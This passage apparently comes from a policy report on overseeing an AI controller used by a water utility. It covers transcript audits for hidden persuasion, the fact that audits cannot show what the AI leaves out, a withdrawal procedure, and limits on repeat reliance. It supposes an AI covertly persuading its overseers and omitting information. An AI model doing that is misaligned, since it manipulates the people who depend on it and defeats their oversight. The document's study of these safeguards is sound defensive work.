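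Outside review can help detect influence on people's beliefs. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so independent auditors could look for it there. The utility should record every conversation with the controller and give the transcripts to a reviewer who has never dealt with it. Since AI systems can out-argue expert debaters, the reviewer should read the transcripts but not interview the controller. Velez and colleagues proposed audits but did not measure how much persuasion an auditor would catch. Transcripts also cannot show what the controller left out.

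Frimpong proposes a procedure for withdrawing AI systems that includes reviewing past incidents and naming a person responsible for what remains. An organisation that follows it has to produce evidence of its own failures, so Frimpong expects few to adopt it unless regulators or large customers require it and protect honest reports from punishment. The paper does not test the procedure on a real withdrawal.

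Limits on repeat invitations would stop dependence from building up. The utility could require its own engineers to repair at least one fault between visits, or use a controller from a different company each time. Some faults will then take longer to fix. The utility will also face pressure to make exceptions for emergencies, and a government that asks for foreign troops usually believes it has an emergency too. The utility could allow an exception only when the water supply is at risk and manual control has failed, and count that visit towards the limit.
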